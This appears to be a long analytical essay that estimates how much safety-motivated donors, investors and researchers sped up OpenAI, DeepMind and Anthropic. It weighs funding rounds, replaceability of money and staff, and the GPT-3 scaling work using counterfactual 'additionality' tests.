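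A single gift is the right unit for deciding whether to make that gift, or for judging the decision afterwards, but it is too small for judging a funder who gave repeatedly. Suppose the lab needs $95 million and A pays the $38 million in 19 instalments of $2 million. The lab could lose any one instalment and still succeed. A could therefore argue that each instalment made no difference, even though the lab would have failed without A's support.

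In a related criticism, Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that effective altruism's methods for assessing charities rely on an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts. If a lab needs a minimum sum, judging each extra dollar by itself could mislead a donor, because only the dollar that reaches the minimum would appear to achieve anything.

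For most questions about responsibility, it makes sense to count together everything a funder gave a lab as part of one decision. Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI all three of its instalments at once, so they belong together. Musk's case is less clear, because he decided on his quarterly gifts as he went along and stopped them in 2017. His gifts up to then could count as one policy, and the rent he kept paying as another.

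Whether to combine different funders depends on why their decisions were linked. Return to the lab that needs $70 million.

- If B gives only because A has given, A's withdrawal removes both gifts. A alone then made all the difference, through crowding in. If there was only a 30% chance that B would have followed A out, A's gift raised the lab's chance of success by 30 percentage points.
- If A and B both gave because the same adviser recommended the lab, neither donor's decision affected the other's. Each still made no difference, but the adviser's recommendation made all of it.
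- If A and B gave for unrelated reasons, it is still true that the lab needed at least one of them. But no single decision could have removed both gifts, so the group's effect is of little use in judging either donor.

The second case matters most for the safety movement. Someone who spreads the argument that careful people should build advanced AI before careless people do may influence several funders. To judge the argument's effect, we should imagine that none of them had accepted it, so a funder can't answer the criticism by showing that another funder who believed the same argument would have provided the money.

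Showing that funders were linked in this way requires evidence, such as shared advisers, joint negotiations, or letters in which one funder gave another's support as a reason to join. Similar beliefs are weaker evidence. Musk and Open Philanthropy both worried about advanced AI, but Open Philanthropy kept paying after Musk stopped his quarterly gifts. They evidently weren't following a single plan by then, though the same worry may have brought both to OpenAI.

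Estimates of how far OpenAI would have fallen behind without each of two contributors can't be added together. If each would have partly made up for the other's absence, losing both would have delayed OpenAI by more than the sum of the two separate delays, unless the larger shortfall had pushed the founders to take on investors sooner.

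## Did safety-minded investors in DeepMind and Anthropic displace other investors?

Jaan Tallinn's aim of displacing "money that doesn't care" is odd for an investor, because it works best when his money adds nothing to a company's total funding. If he replaces a venture capitalist who would have paid the same sum, d in the displacement formula is 1 and only the ownership of the shares changes. If nobody else would have paid as much, he has added money to a business that he thinks could end in catastrophe.

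The aim of displacing other investors also conflicts with having influence. A lab that could easily replace Tallinn has little reason to do as he asks, and if it depends on him enough that it has to listen, his money is speeding it up. He can avoid this conflict only if the founders have plenty of offers and still prefer his. Tallinn believes this was true of Anthropic's founders in 2021. DeepMind's founders had far fewer offers in 2010.

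### DeepMind's first money

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AI with general intelligence. That August, Hassabis and Legg went to the Singularity Summit, MIRI's conference in San Francisco, hoping to meet Peter Thiel, who helped fund it. Hassabis caught Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess, and the founders got to pitch him. Thiel's side reportedly supplied about £1.4 million of the first £2 million. Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, and Elon Musk joined later. Musk reportedly put in $5 million. Press reports put DeepMind's total funding at around $50 million by the time Google bought it in January 2014.

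Semafor describes Tallinn as an early backer and board member of DeepMind but doesn't give the amount he invested. If the reported figures are right, he supplied at most £600,000 of the first £2 million.

It is also somewhat uncertain whether Tallinn and Musk invested in DeepMind for safety reasons. Kahn (2020) wrote in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that investing in DeepMind was what first made both men worry about AI, which would make their original stakes ordinary investments. But Tallinn had a long meeting with Yudkowsky in March 2009, before DeepMind existed, so his stake was probably safety-motivated. Musk has said he invested to keep an eye on the technology and not for the return, though he said so only after DeepMind was sold.

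On the barrier test, DeepMind's obstacle was clearly disbelief, since few investors in 2010 took human-level AI seriously. Hassabis has recalled that the founders could hardly raise any money and that he went without pay for a couple of years. Founders may exaggerate their early struggles, but Sam Altman, who runs a rival company, gave a similar account in 2023. He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding at a time when general AI was far outside respectable opinion.

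It is less clear that Tallinn's own money overcame this barrier. Thiel had been giving money to MIRI for years and needed less persuading than most investors. He could put in £1.4 million, and could probably have found another £600,000 if the founders had needed it. Tallinn's standing as a Skype founder may have reassured people, but the founders had crossed the Atlantic to find Thiel.

In carbon markets, the CDM also accepted a project as additional if it was the first of its kind, meaning that no earlier project in the area had used a comparable technology for the same purpose. Whether DeepMind would pass this test depends on how broadly one draws the category. It was close to being the first company in Britain set up to build general intelligence, but it was also one of many machine-learning research groups. Critics and defenders of the funders can each pick the category that suits them.

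Vicarious, an American lab also founded in 2010 to pursue general intelligence, raised $15 million in 2012. Its backers included Founders Fund and Moskovitz, and the same few people were funding both Vicarious and DeepMind. The investment is therefore little evidence of what anyone else would have paid, or that money for such labs was easier to find than Hassabis remembers.

Perhaps half of Tallinn's share of the first round was additional, at most £300,000, which might have paid for a handful of researchers for a year. Hassabis and Legg's introduction to Thiel through MIRI's conference probably mattered more. Without it, they would have needed another wealthy investor who believed in their project to replace 70% of the round, and could easily have spent a year looking. The introduction came from the safety movement rather than from a safety-motivated investor, so its effect counts only if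 the baseline is a world where the movement never arose.

### How 2012 changed the market

DeepMind would not have had to wait long for investors to change their minds. In 2011 Google started Google Brain, a research group that trained large neural networks on the company's own computers. In 2012 the group showed that a network could learn to recognise cats from unlabelled stills from YouTube videos. That autumn three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on two graphics chips made for video games. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

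None of this depended on safety-motivated money, and it also changed what companies would pay for AI researchers. The three Toronto researchers formed a company and auctioned it that December, and Google bought it for $44 million. Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid, but DeepMind could offer little except its own shares and soon dropped out. By the end of 2013 Facebook had opened an AI laboratory and made its own approach to DeepMind.

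Musk's $5 million was probably much easier to replace than Tallinn's first cheque, because Horizons Ventures was investing for profit and, by 2013, at least two of the world's richest companies were interested in DeepMind. A reasonable guess is that other investors would have supplied 70–90% of whatever safety-minded backers put in after 2012. Google then bought DeepMind for a price that press reports put at between $400 million and $650 million, and funded it from its own profits from 2014 onwards.

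The events of 2012 show that neural networks would have attracted large sums even if DeepMind had never existed, but they are weaker evidence about the company itself. DeepMind specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and its first famous result, at the end of 2013, was a program that learned to play Atari games. Google Brain and the Toronto group were mostly working on images and speech. If DeepMind had started a year or two late, image recognition would have improved just as quickly, but game-playing programs could well have arrived later.

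### Anthropic's first round

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and raised $124 million in May 2021. Anthropic's announcement (2021) names Tallinn as lead investor and lists James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among the other investors. It doesn't include the amount each invested. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center all worked to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Moskovitz invested on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president.

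Accounts differ on who contacted whom first. Semafor reported that Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. Both may be true. The second account fits displacement a little better because the other investors might have funded Anthropic in Tallinn's place, but the fact that Amodei approached them doesn't show that any would have invested.

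In a 2025 online exchange with critics, Tallinn said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they funded several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He thought Anthropic would have raised as much, perhaps at a better valuation, but that its founders didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

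If Tallinn is right about the valuation, the founders accepted a lower price to have him as an investor. For example, if his group valued the company at $500 million, including the new money, and venture capitalists would have valued it at $620 million, the founders would have had to sell 24.8% of the company to raise $124 million, instead of 20%. They would have given up nearly 5% more of Anthropic to get the investors they preferred, which is the situation in which Tallinn's strategy could work.

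Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp who wants to restrict AI development, argued that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Moskovitz. After Tallinn replied, Ellen accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. This concession went against Ellen's own argument, but it was based on Tallinn's reply and added no new evidence.

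Ellen also argued more broadly that Anthropic could have lost much of its support if the whole safety community had turned against it. Tallinn partly agreed. He acknowledged that his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety resembles Moskovitz's, and that the criticism is fair if he is in effect choosing for everyone who reasons as he does. The right test is therefore to imagine the round without any of its safety-minded investors.

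#### Twenty-one refusals

The best evidence against Tallinn's view comes from Anj Midha, an early investor in Anthropic. According to the notes to 20VC's podcast interview *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned the company down. An unsigned summary of the interview, Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*, adds that Midha had made the introductions, that most of the investors asked what GPT-3 was, and that the founders cut their target from $500 million to $100 million. Several of the founders had built GPT-3, a language model, at OpenAI.

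If this is accurate, it casts doubt on Tallinn's account. Founders who were avoiding venture capital would hardly have met 22 venture capitalists, and a company that wanted $500 million but raised $124 million had no other investors waiting to invest.

But Midha benefits from a reputation for seeing what others missed, and the summary seems to combine events from different years. It credits Sam Bankman-Fried and Amazon with rescuing the first round, but Bankman-Fried invested in 2022 and Amazon in 2023, so some of the refusals may belong to a later round. Refusals are also common for companies that raise money easily, since a round needs only a few investors.

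#### Other labs that raised venture capital

Tallinn's comparison with other OpenAI offshoots is a version of the common practice test. The table adds two close competitors founded by people from Google and DeepMind, and gives the sums announced or reported at the time.

| Company | Founders | Date | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariant | Left OpenAI in 2017 | July 2021 | $80 million |
| Cohere | Two of the three had worked at Google Brain | September 2021 | $40 million |
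| Adept | One had been a vice-president at OpenAI | April 2022 | $65 million |
| Inflection | One was a founder of DeepMind | Spring 2022 | $225 million |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist | September 2024 | $1 billion |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief | July 2025 | $2 billion |

The last two are the most impressive but the least useful. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, showed investors that a language model could attract an enormous number of paying customers. By 2024 they could also see how much money Anthropic's backers had made. A 2024 funding round is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic didn't need Tallinn, because Anthropic had helped create the enthusiasm behind it.

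Covariant is the only true OpenAI offshoot in the table that raised money in 2021, but it is not a close match for Anthropic. It made software for warehouse robots, already had customers, and had raised smaller sums first. Cohere is a closer match because it also trained large language models. Its team was less celebrated than the people who had built GPT-3, so by the logic of the paired wind farms, if venture capitalists would give Cohere $40 million in 2021, they would very likely have given Anthropic at least that much. An investment of $40 million would have replaced about a third of the $124 million.

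The remaining $84 million is harder to judge. No company in the table raised a first round that large in 2021, but 2021 was a record year for venture capital, and Inflection raised nearly twice as much within a year. So even if Tallinn was wrong about the amount available in May 2021, Anthropic would probably have raised the rest by mid-2022.

Before hearing Midha's story, one might give an 80% chance that ordinary investors would have replaced the whole round. Suppose a run of refusals like the one he describes happens to 30% of companies that could have replaced such a round, and to 80% of those that couldn't. The chance of full replacement falls to

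(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 60%

These inputs are judgements, and the doubts about when the refusals took place would justify a figure somewhat above 60%. At 60%, the first round most likely added nothing to Anthropic's budget, but there is perhaps a 40% chance that without it Anthropic would have been about $84 million short for up to a year. The expected addition is therefore about $34 million, which puts d at a little over 0.7. The safety-minded investors' share of that addition is smaller, because some of the money came from investors such as Schmidt who were not clearly safety-motivated.

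### FTX's $500 million

According to Anthropic, Bankman-Fried led its second round, in April 2022, which raised $580 million, nearly five times as much as the first. The other named investors were Tallinn, McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and two of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, supplied about $500 million, or 86%, in return for non-voting shares. Anthropic had around 40 employees, so the money was mainly for computing power. The company said it would build large-scale infrastructure for experiments.

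FTX's money counts as safety-motivated, with some reservations. Bankman-Fried was the best-known donor in effective altruism and gave heavily to reduce risks from AI, but he also ran a trading business that bought many assets for profit. A jury later convicted him of stealing from FTX's customers.

Tallinn pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic was well on its way by the time FTX invested. That makes it less likely that the company would have closed without the money, but it doesn't show that anyone else would have invested half a billion dollars. Technology shares were falling in the spring of 2022, and venture capitalists were becoming more cautious. At about that time, Adept raised $65 million from venture capitalists and Inflection raised $225 million. If Anthropic could have raised only as much as either company in place of FTX's money, it would have been $275–435 million short, and d for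 FTX's investment would be between 0.13 and 0.45.

Anthropic soon found other funding. In early 2023, Semafor reported that Google had recently invested $300 million in the company. But that investment came after ChatGPT's release, and after Anthropic had used money from its second round to train models worth investing in. Without FTX's money, Anthropic might have had less to show Google.

FTX's investment is therefore the safety-motivated one most likely to have given a lab money it could not have found elsewhere, probably for nine to eighteen months. How much it sped up Anthropic depends on how quickly the company spent it. If Anthropic still had $300 million in the bank when Google invested, most of FTX's money had by then only let the founders plan more boldly.

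These two rounds were tiny compared with what followed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it. The first round was less than 0.1% of that total, and the first two together were 0.5%. In November, the IPO brought in about $93.5 billion more for the company and selling shareholders, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. The later funding doesn't show that the early money was replaceable, but it does mean that any shortage ended long ago, so a lasting effect would have to come from a head start in 2021 and 2022.

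### Did it matter whose money it was?

Tallinn's 2023 remark about Anthropic, "this is proliferation", can be reconciled with his 2025 claim. He was talking about the arrival of another competitor, and if venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic without him, that competitor would have arrived anyway. His case then depends on what he could do with the shares that they couldn't.

Tallinn conceded that pointing to "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic hire its first staff, though he wasn't sure. Researchers worried about AI might plausibly trust a company more if Tallinn and Moskovitz had invested in it. But the founders were already well known among such researchers, and the core team had left OpenAI together before the round closed. If venture capitalists had funded Anthropic instead, it might have lost a few cautious recruits. If those recruits mattered, the investors' reputations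 sped up Anthropic even if their money didn't.

An investor can also seem to vouch for a company. Ellen told Tallinn that people could reasonably take his investment as an endorsement, that it would be harder for him to criticise Anthropic afterwards, and that he could have published his concerns before investing. Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a real downside. He had hesitated over it at the time and discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. He still didn't think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined.

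Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose proposal for digital money anticipated Bitcoin, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans and its views on safety, or to take part personally in something he thought increased the danger. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. These reasons would apply even if he were certain that a venture capitalist would invest in his place, so Tallinn's argument about displacement doesn't address them.

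Despite these drawbacks, Tallinn could hope to influence how Anthropic was run. He chose not to take a board seat and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser served until 2024, but there is no public record of a decision that he changed. Tallinn said that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but held it back. An impatient venture capitalist might have objected, so displacing one might have delayed the release. But the founders made the decision, and they had left OpenAI partly over safety, so they may well have resisted such pressure.

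Tallinn judged in 2023 that the strategy had failed. That spring, his Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems, but Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign it. Anthropic said that it never signs petitions. Tallinn had a strong incentive to defend his investments, so his disappointment is good evidence that he had less influence than he had hoped.

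The investors may have had more effect on the terms. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure that gives outside shareholders little control. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. Strategic business partners hold most of a separate class of non-voting shares. Amazon and Google together hold stakes worth about $316 billion in a company worth $1.1 trillion, by Quiroz-Gutierrez's figures, and no venture firm owns more than 5%.

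Founders with patient early investors could more easily still have that much control in 2026. A venture firm leading the first round would normally have asked for a board seat and a say over later fundraising, while FTX invested $500 million without getting a vote. The safety-minded investors may not be responsible for the whole arrangement, since big commercial partners later accepted non-voting shares too, and startup founders with many offers often keep control. Mowshowitz also doubts that the arrangement does much for safety. He notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and he says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

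### Using the returns for safety

Even an investor with no influence can decide what to do with the profits. Tallinn said that he gives more as his wealth rises, and that his donations are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares do best. If he displaced a venture capitalist completely, the profits on his shares went to a donor who cared about safety instead of to a venture firm's clients.

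The argument is strongest in hindsight. Someone who asked Wei Dai whether he regretted refusing to invest put the return he had missed at 350 times the original investment. At that rate, $10 million becomes $3.5 billion, and an investor who gives half of that to safety work donates $1.75 billion. Donating the $10 million directly in 2021 might have done more good per dollar, because the field was small and short of money. But even if each dollar did ten times as much good then, investing would have done 17.5 times as much good overall.

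In 2021, nobody could count on a 350-fold return. An investor who expected to triple $10 million would have expected to have $15 million for safety. On the same assumption, that would be worth only $1.5 million in 2021 terms, so the investor should have given the $10 million away at once. Carbon markets count only figures that were valid at the time of the decision, and by that rule Tallinn's choice looks much less obvious. He also has to weigh the profits against any harm done by the additional part of his money.

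Timing is another weakness. Tallinn acknowledged that he couldn't easily sell his stakes in private companies, and that this would undermine his policy if dangerous AI arrived soon. Any help his money gave Anthropic came in 2021 and 2022, but large returns came only with the share sale in November 2026. His grants grew only modestly in the meantime. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes about half of his donations, gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) estimated his assets at €15.5 billion on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, so he could now give far more. Anthropic's founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares, but the promises are not legally binding and the money doesn't have to go to AI safety.

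Wei Dai doubted that more money would help. He said he didn't regret missing the profits, partly because he found it hard to identify people or projects he could be confident wouldn't do more harm than good. He thought well-meaning people often make things worse, and gave Anthropic as an example. An investor who plans to compensate for speeding up AI by giving away the profits therefore has to be good at choosing grants as well as shares.

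The largest safety-motivated investment in Anthropic, made by FTX, produced no such grants. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, seven months after the second round. Its administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying customers and other creditors.

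## Did safety-motivated researchers speed up the labs they joined?

Anthropic's founders could raise $124 million in 2021 largely because several of them had built GPT-3 at OpenAI. Some had also worked on the dangers of AI for years. If they sped up OpenAI while they were there, they may have done more to advance AI than any safety-motivated donor. One donor's money can replace another's, but in the late 2010s few researchers knew how to train a very large language model, and fewer wanted to.

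Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, estimates that the computing for GPT-3 cost about $49 million, including trial runs, and that the core team had 25 people. In an average project of this kind, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries. Google and DeepMind already had the money, engineers, data and computers to build such a model. Cottier concludes that they mainly lacked the insight that these models would be so useful and improve so predictably with size. For developers in general, the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a lack of expertise.

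The scarcity of people didn't last. Cottier estimated that by 2022 a group with $10 million for computing could reproduce GPT-3 with about four people who had two years' combined experience of large models. With $2 million, it would have needed skills and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had.

### What a hire adds

Suppose a researcher would complete w useful experiments a year at a lab, and the next-best candidate would complete r. The lab gains w − r by hiring the researcher. The effect on AI as a whole also depends on what each of them would do elsewhere. If the researcher would have completed w′ in another job, and the candidate completes r′ after losing out, then

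gain to the field = (w − r) + (r′ − w′)

Only experiments that make AI more capable count. The table takes w = 10 and r = 7.

| What the researcher would otherwise do | What the losing candidate does | Gain to the lab | Gain to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar work at a rival lab (w′ = 8) | Joins another AI company (r′ = 5) | 3 | 0 |
| Safety theory (w′ = 0) | Leaves AI (r′ = 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Safety theory (w′ = 0) | Joins another AI company (r′ = 5) | 3 | 8 |

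In the last row, the field gains more than the lab because two people now work on making AI more capable instead of one. This assumes the second company would otherwise have left its post empty. If the candidate took the post from somebody else, the calculation would also have to include what that person did instead.

If nobody else could or would do the job, r is zero and the lab gains all ten experiments. The dispute about OpenAI is largely about how close r was to zero.

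### The people behind GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. GPT-3, which followed in May 2020, had 175 billion. Between the two, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that a language model's prediction error L falls smoothly as its number of parameters N rises, given enough data:

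L = (K / N)^0.076

Here K is a constant. Doubling N cuts the error by about 5%, and going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's cuts it by about 30%. So before paying to train a very large model, a lab could estimate how well it would predict text.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3, listed who did what, and so did the scaling laws paper. These are the contributors with the clearest links to AI safety:

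| Person | Part in the work |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-led the team behind GPT-2, guided the scaling laws research, designed and led GPT-3 |
| Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish | Led the scaling laws research, predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and used the laws to help plan GPT-3 |
| Tom Brown | Helped write the software for the scaling laws experiments, and helped build and train GPT-3 |
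| Ben Mann | Helped gather GPT-3's data, and helped build and train it |
| Jack Clark | Led the analysis of GPT-3's ethical impacts |
| Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving | Discussed the scaling of language models with the team early on |

Amodei describes a slightly larger role on his own website, where he says he led the development of both GPT-2 and GPT-3. Everyone in the table except Christiano and Irving later left for Anthropic.

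Leaving for Anthropic shows what they thought by the end of 2020, but it is weaker evidence of their motives in 2018. For some of them there is earlier evidence. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the two co-founders recall that members of the team had worked together on safety research such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Brown helped write the 2017 paper that introduced RLHF. The case for counting Kaplan and Mann as safety-motivated at the time is weaker.

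They have given several reasons for scaling up language models:

- They wanted a model that could understand human feedback. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that it should be strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values". He later said that earlier models hadn't been smart enough for RLHF.
- They wanted to forecast AI. Chris Olah, another Anthropic founder, recalled that the scaling work belonged to Amodei's safety team because good forecasts would make people take the team seriously. Amodei agreed.
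- They wanted a lead. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the results immediately, which would leave time to make them safe.
- They feared a "hardware overhang". If researchers waited while chips improved, somebody could later scale up far more suddenly. Christiano has described this as a common argument at OpenAI in its early days.

Amodei's 2019 remark deserves the most weight, because he made it before many people blamed his team for starting a race. It suggests that concern about safety was one cause of the scaling work. If Amodei had never worried about AI, he might have left language models to others or stayed at Google Brain, where he worked before OpenAI.

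### Would OpenAI have done it without them?

Remmelt Ellen argued in 2025 that Amodei's circle acted as "moderate accelerationists" who sped up AI and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so. Much of Ellen's evidence comes from Hao's book about OpenAI.

Hao's account suggests that OpenAI would have moved more slowly without Amodei. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the most powerful chips then available, and Amodei wanted to train a single model on all of them. Until then, researchers had considered a few dozen chips a lot. Many of his colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some argued for scaling up in smaller steps.

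The researchers may also have helped bring in the money for those chips. In early 2019 Bill Gates was the last important sceptic at Microsoft about investing $1 billion in OpenAI, and the lab's game-playing programs and robots hadn't impressed him. That April, OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. This is crowding in, though employees rather than a donor attracted the money. That makes the effects of people and money at OpenAI harder to separate.

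Other companies were slow to follow. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, urged his division to pool its computers to train one giant model. According to Hao, Google's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Facebook researchers also failed to interest their leaders. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

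Ellen's case is weakest on whether others could have replaced the circle. By Ellen's account, Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling of these models, and Alec Radford led the work alongside Amodei. Radford had built the first GPT and was the first to show that language models could pick up a task from a few examples. The GPT-3 paper calls Sutskever an early advocate of scaling such models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also backed Amodei's plan for GPT-3. So OpenAI had other capable people who wanted to do much the same thing, although Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group had believed in scaling more strongly than most of their colleagues.

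The group's departure at the end of 2020 offers a partial test. OpenAI lost the person who had led GPT-3 and several of the people who built it, but it still released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. So OpenAI could evidently manage without them by 2021. This is weaker evidence that it could have done so in 2019, because they left behind a trained model, working software and the scaling laws.

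Anthropic's early progress suggests how much know-how its founders brought from OpenAI. One commenter on Cottier's study guessed that the new company had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after it began. Meta, the first company to deliberately copy GPT-3 and succeed, published its result 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. But Meta's project took about 78 days, with a core team of 11. Most of the delay came before Meta started, so companies probably lacked the willingness to copy GPT-3 more than the skill.

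If OpenAI had taken the smaller steps some colleagues wanted, making its models ten times larger each year, it would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, about nine months later than it did. If Sutskever had pushed as hard as Amodei did, the delay might have been only three months. If losing five or six key people had also slowed the engineering, the delay might have been 18 months. Three to 18 months is therefore a reasonable range for how much these researchers sped up OpenAI's own progress, though it is based more on judgement than on measurement.

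### Replies to Ellen

One person who replied to Ellen accepted that GPT-3 had clearly brought advanced AI closer, but thought that the sooner GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, the better. They argued that if everyone had waited to scale up language models, better chips would have made progress much faster once it began, and that starting earlier gave people more time to study the systems while they were still weak. They also thought it safer for companies that worry about AI to be in the lead.

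Ellen answered that the race after ChatGPT had led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest more in chips, so starting early also made later chips arrive sooner. The commenter agreed that chips were further along as a result, but still expected progress to be more gradual than after a late start. Neither could quantify the two effects. The commenter, who was defending the labs, accepted that they had sped up AI and argued only that the speedup was worth having.

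The commenter also said that an ordinary recruit today, unlike the leaders of GPT-3, probably has very little effect on the pace of AI. This fits the formula, because a lab with thousands of applicants can find a next-best candidate who is nearly as good, so w − r is close to zero.

### Greenblatt's estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He guessed on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 that people at OpenAI with effective altruist or similar motives had brought AI timelines forward by six months to three years. He thought Open Philanthropy's $30 million had a tiny effect by comparison.

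Greenblatt gave no calculation for his guess, which seems to rest on how much these people contributed in total. He noted that his figure was higher than those of most people he talked to. He was defending the OpenAI grant, which he thought was probably Open Philanthropy's best, so his volunteering such a large speed-up makes the estimate more credible. But attributing a large speed-up to the people also made the grant look harmless, as long as the grant hadn't brought them in. He later added that the grant wasn't responsible for most of them working there. The dates partly support him, since Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, the year before the grant.

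Several facts support a figure near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. Other companies were already building large language models. The GPT-3 paper lists earlier models from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters respectively. The largest had 11 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and came out a year after it. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, even if OpenAI had stopped.

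The scaling laws weren't unique to OpenAI either. Kaplan and colleagues cite a 2017 Baidu study of how performance depends on the size of models and datasets. They also note that another team's paper with similar predictions appeared just after they finished their own. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had published neither the scaling laws nor GPT-3, someone else would have discovered one or the other in about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

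Safety-minded staff also delayed some releases. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 by about nine months, and Cottier estimates that it published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. These delays slowed OpenAI's rivals but not OpenAI itself.

Other evidence points to a longer speed-up. Cottier's six-month estimate is for a world without two papers, in which everyone could still learn from GPT-2. Without Amodei's team, GPT-2 itself might have been smaller or come later. Few people expected GPT-3 to matter, even after reading about it. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay for the model's second anniversary, reports that most readers scoffed at the waste of training a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 for moderately better test scores. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3, although it had far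 more computers than OpenAI.

Some of the parallel work was also connected to the safety movement. DeepMind was the quickest to respond, producing a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. One reason may be that Geoffrey Irving, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, had moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there in favour of scaling up language models. An estimate of what would have happened without safety-motivated researchers therefore has to leave out Irving's memo as well as Amodei's team, and DeepMind would then look slower.

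A speedup of six to 18 months in the arrival of something like GPT-3 is therefore easier to defend than one of three years. For the effect to be three years, OpenAI's other leaders would have had to be slow to scale up, and Google, Microsoft and DeepMind would all have had to miss what their own larger models could do. Greenblatt's range also covers later work at OpenAI, including the use of RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a product, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

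### Careers advice and training

The safety movement also affects how many such researchers there are. 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of effective altruism, has recommended jobs at leading labs for years. Its job board lists Anthropic jobs only if they have some connection to safety. Ellen objects that people who join for safety reasons can still end up working on capabilities or products.

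*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* includes a debate about whether safety-motivated recruits are replaceable. One person asked why an effective altruist filling a post would be worse than anyone else filling it, unless effective altruists are more capable. The reply was that considering one person's decision at a time is too narrow, and that the better question is what would happen if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending the labs.

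Both are right, but they use different baselines. A lab that loses one recruit hires the next person on its list, who may be almost as good. If 50 people turn it down, it has to go 50 places further down the list, and the last person it hires may be much worse. The total effect of careers advice can therefore be larger than the sum of what each recruit adds.

Training programmes raise a similar problem. In *Agrippa's Shortform*, the forum user Agrippa describes an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that enabling five capabilities researchers seems worthwhile for each safety researcher gained. Agrippa objects less to the arithmetic than to how comfortable people are with it. But the arithmetic also has to account for what would have happened without the programme. If four of the five would have gone into capabilities work anyway, the programme added one researcher of each kind. If the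 safety researcher would also have entered the field without help, it added only a capabilities researcher.

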